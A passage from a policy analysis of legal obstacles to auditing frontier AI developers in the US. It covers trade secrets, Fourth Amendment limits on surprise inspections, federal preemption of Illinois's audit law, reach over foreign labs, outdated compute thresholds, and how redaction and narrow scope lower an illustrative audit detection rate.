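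Neither decision prevents auditors or regulators from reading secrets in confidence, so trade-secret law is a weak reason to restrict their access. Illinois's SB 315 already exempts specified information from freedom-of-information requests (LegiScan, *IL SB0315*, 2026). Legislators could have kept the state's copies confidential by extending this exemption to full audit reports, instead of letting developers redact what they send to the state.

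### Surprise inspections

The Fourth Amendment's ban on unreasonable searches limits access rights and inspections. In *Marshall v. Barlow's* (1978), the Supreme Court held that workplace safety inspectors need a warrant if an owner refuses to let them in. Inspectors can get one without evidence of a violation by showing that they chose the site under a neutral inspection plan, and a judge can issue it without warning the company. Random, unannounced inspections of AI developers could survive a Fourth Amendment challenge if inspectors got warrants this way.

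On-the-spot inspection demands with automatic penalties for refusal would probably be unconstitutional. In *Los Angeles v. Patel* (2015), the US Supreme Court struck down a rule that let police demand to see hotel guest registers, because hotels had no chance to have a neutral decision-maker review a demand before they faced penalties for refusing it. The Court allows more intrusive inspections in "closely regulated" industries, but said it had recognised only four: alcohol sales, firearms dealing, mining and car scrapyards. AI development would be hard to add to that list while so few laws regulate it.

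Hiring private auditors doesn't necessarily avoid the Fourth Amendment's limits on searches. In *Skinner v. Railway Labor Executives' Association* (1989), the Supreme Court treated drug tests by private railways as government searches, partly because federal rules encouraged them, but upheld the tests as reasonable. An audit law would be easier to defend if it limited auditors to material relevant to safety and gave the company a quick way to challenge a request.

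The Constitution also makes it hard to protect a federal inspector of auditors from politics. In *Free Enterprise Fund v. PCAOB* (2010), the Supreme Court struck down a double layer of protection against dismissal for the PCAOB's board members. The board kept operating and collecting compulsory fees. A new inspector of AI auditors could be funded the same way, but Congress couldn't give its leaders the double protection that the Court struck down.

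### Federal override and foreign developers

Congress can override state law, so it could cancel Illinois's audits before they start. A president can't do that alone, because an executive order can direct federal lawyers to challenge a state law in court but can't repeal the law. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Promotes Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (2026) mentions one such order, issued in December 2025 and meant to protect companies from varying state laws. The administration has also proposed a national framework that would override state AI laws without creating new regulators, according to AGORA's *White House National Policy Framework for AI 2026* (2026), but Congress would have to enact it.

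A single national rule can help detection by sparing scarce experts from checking the same records repeatedly for slightly different state audits. But overriding state rules helps only if the federal rule requires an audit at least as good as those it replaces. A federal minimum that let states add requirements would avoid the risk of weaker audits, but some duplication would remain. As a compromise, Illinois lets its emergency management agency accept compliance with a federal standard in place of the state's if it judges the two substantially equivalent.

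Without a federal law, state laws can affect companies well beyond state borders. Crowell & Moring's *Illinois Imposes Transparency and Safety Obligations on Frontier AI Systems* notes that the laws in California, New York and Illinois apply to any frontier developer whose models are accessible to users there. The Supreme Court has tolerated similar effects in other industries. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), it rejected a challenge to California's ban on selling pork from tightly confined pigs, although most of the affected farms were in other states. States could also require audits of the AI they buy, because federal law generally gives them more freedom as customers than as regulators.

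To make a foreign developer accept an audit, a government needs something it can withhold. China let PCAOB inspectors in after a 2020 US law threatened to stop trading in Chinese companies' shares if their auditors remained closed to inspection. A government could similarly bar a developer from its market for refusing an audit. That threat is weaker against a company that lets people download its model's weights for free, because they could keep running their copies.

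Auditors can already run white-box tests without permission on models whose weights anyone can download. They still can't get access to a foreign company's records, staff or unreleased models, so the limits of jurisdiction restrict access to documents most. Revenue thresholds such as Illinois's can also exempt a foreign laboratory that earns little, however capable its models are.

### Ageing rules and dependent regulators

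Frontier AI changes faster than legislation. Illinois legislators voted in May 2026 for audits that begin in 2028, by which time developers will probably have replaced every model they were selling in 2026. The computing threshold of 10^26 operations will also become outdated. Crowell & Moring reports that only a handful of models exceed it today, but that analysts expect about 30 to do so by 2027 and more than 200 by 2030. Regulators may then spend much of their time on ordinary models, and better training methods may produce dangerous models below the threshold.

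A regulator that can adjust the threshold would keep up better. The June executive order leaves the threshold to the director of the National Security Agency. This is flexible, but outsiders can't easily object to a threshold inside a confidential framework. SB 813 is probably the better model because it requires California's agency to review its criteria regularly and publish them.

*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi, 2026) argues that governments may entrench bad rules if they act too early, but leave people exposed to serious risks if they wait. The paper proposes letting companies design their own safety practices and giving government bodies the power to verify them. This suits a field that changes quickly, but it assumes that the government can recognise a weak practice.

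Governments often depend on the companies for that knowledge. The accord's signatories will meet to set safety standards, and California's working groups need their engineers. People also move between government and the companies. *Trust but Verify* came from a group with one member now at Anthropic, another now at California's emergency services office, and an adviser who has joined OpenAI. Such moves spread expertise, but they mean officials may be judging the work of former colleagues or possible future employers.

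Voluntary pledges also make officials dependent on companies, because officials who want companies to keep cooperating have a reason not to press them. The accord sets no penalty for missing a deadline. Consumer-protection law offers limited protection, since a company that falsely advertises an independent audit may be deceiving its customers, but it does not stop a company from honestly announcing a weak audit.

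### How governments can lower the detection rate

A government can also lower the detection rate without changing the auditors' skill. In the invented example from the start, the detection rate was 30%. If a legislature narrows the scope of audits so that coverage halves from 0.8 to 0.4, the rate falls to 15%. If it also lets developers redact a third of the reported findings, the reporting factor falls from 0.9 to 0.6 and the detection rate falls to 10%.

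Budget decisions affect audits more slowly. California's Government Operations Agency estimated that running a 2025 version of AB 1405 would cost $5 million to $10 million a year, according to the California Senate Appropriations Committee's *AB 1405* (2025). The enacted version is different and may cost less. If it cost $5 million a year and 50 auditors covered that equally through registration fees, each would pay $100,000 a year, which might push small research groups out of the market. If the state kept fees low without adding money, it would have less to spend on investigating bad auditors.

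If Illinois's audits were finding 30% of failures and Congress overrode the state's audit requirement without replacing it, the detection rate from those audits would drop to zero. Congress could prevent this by delaying any override until federal audits had begun, and by applying it only to developers that had completed a federal audit with at least the same scope and access as Illinois's. It could also fix the Illinois law's main weakness by giving a federal regulator the unredacted reports.
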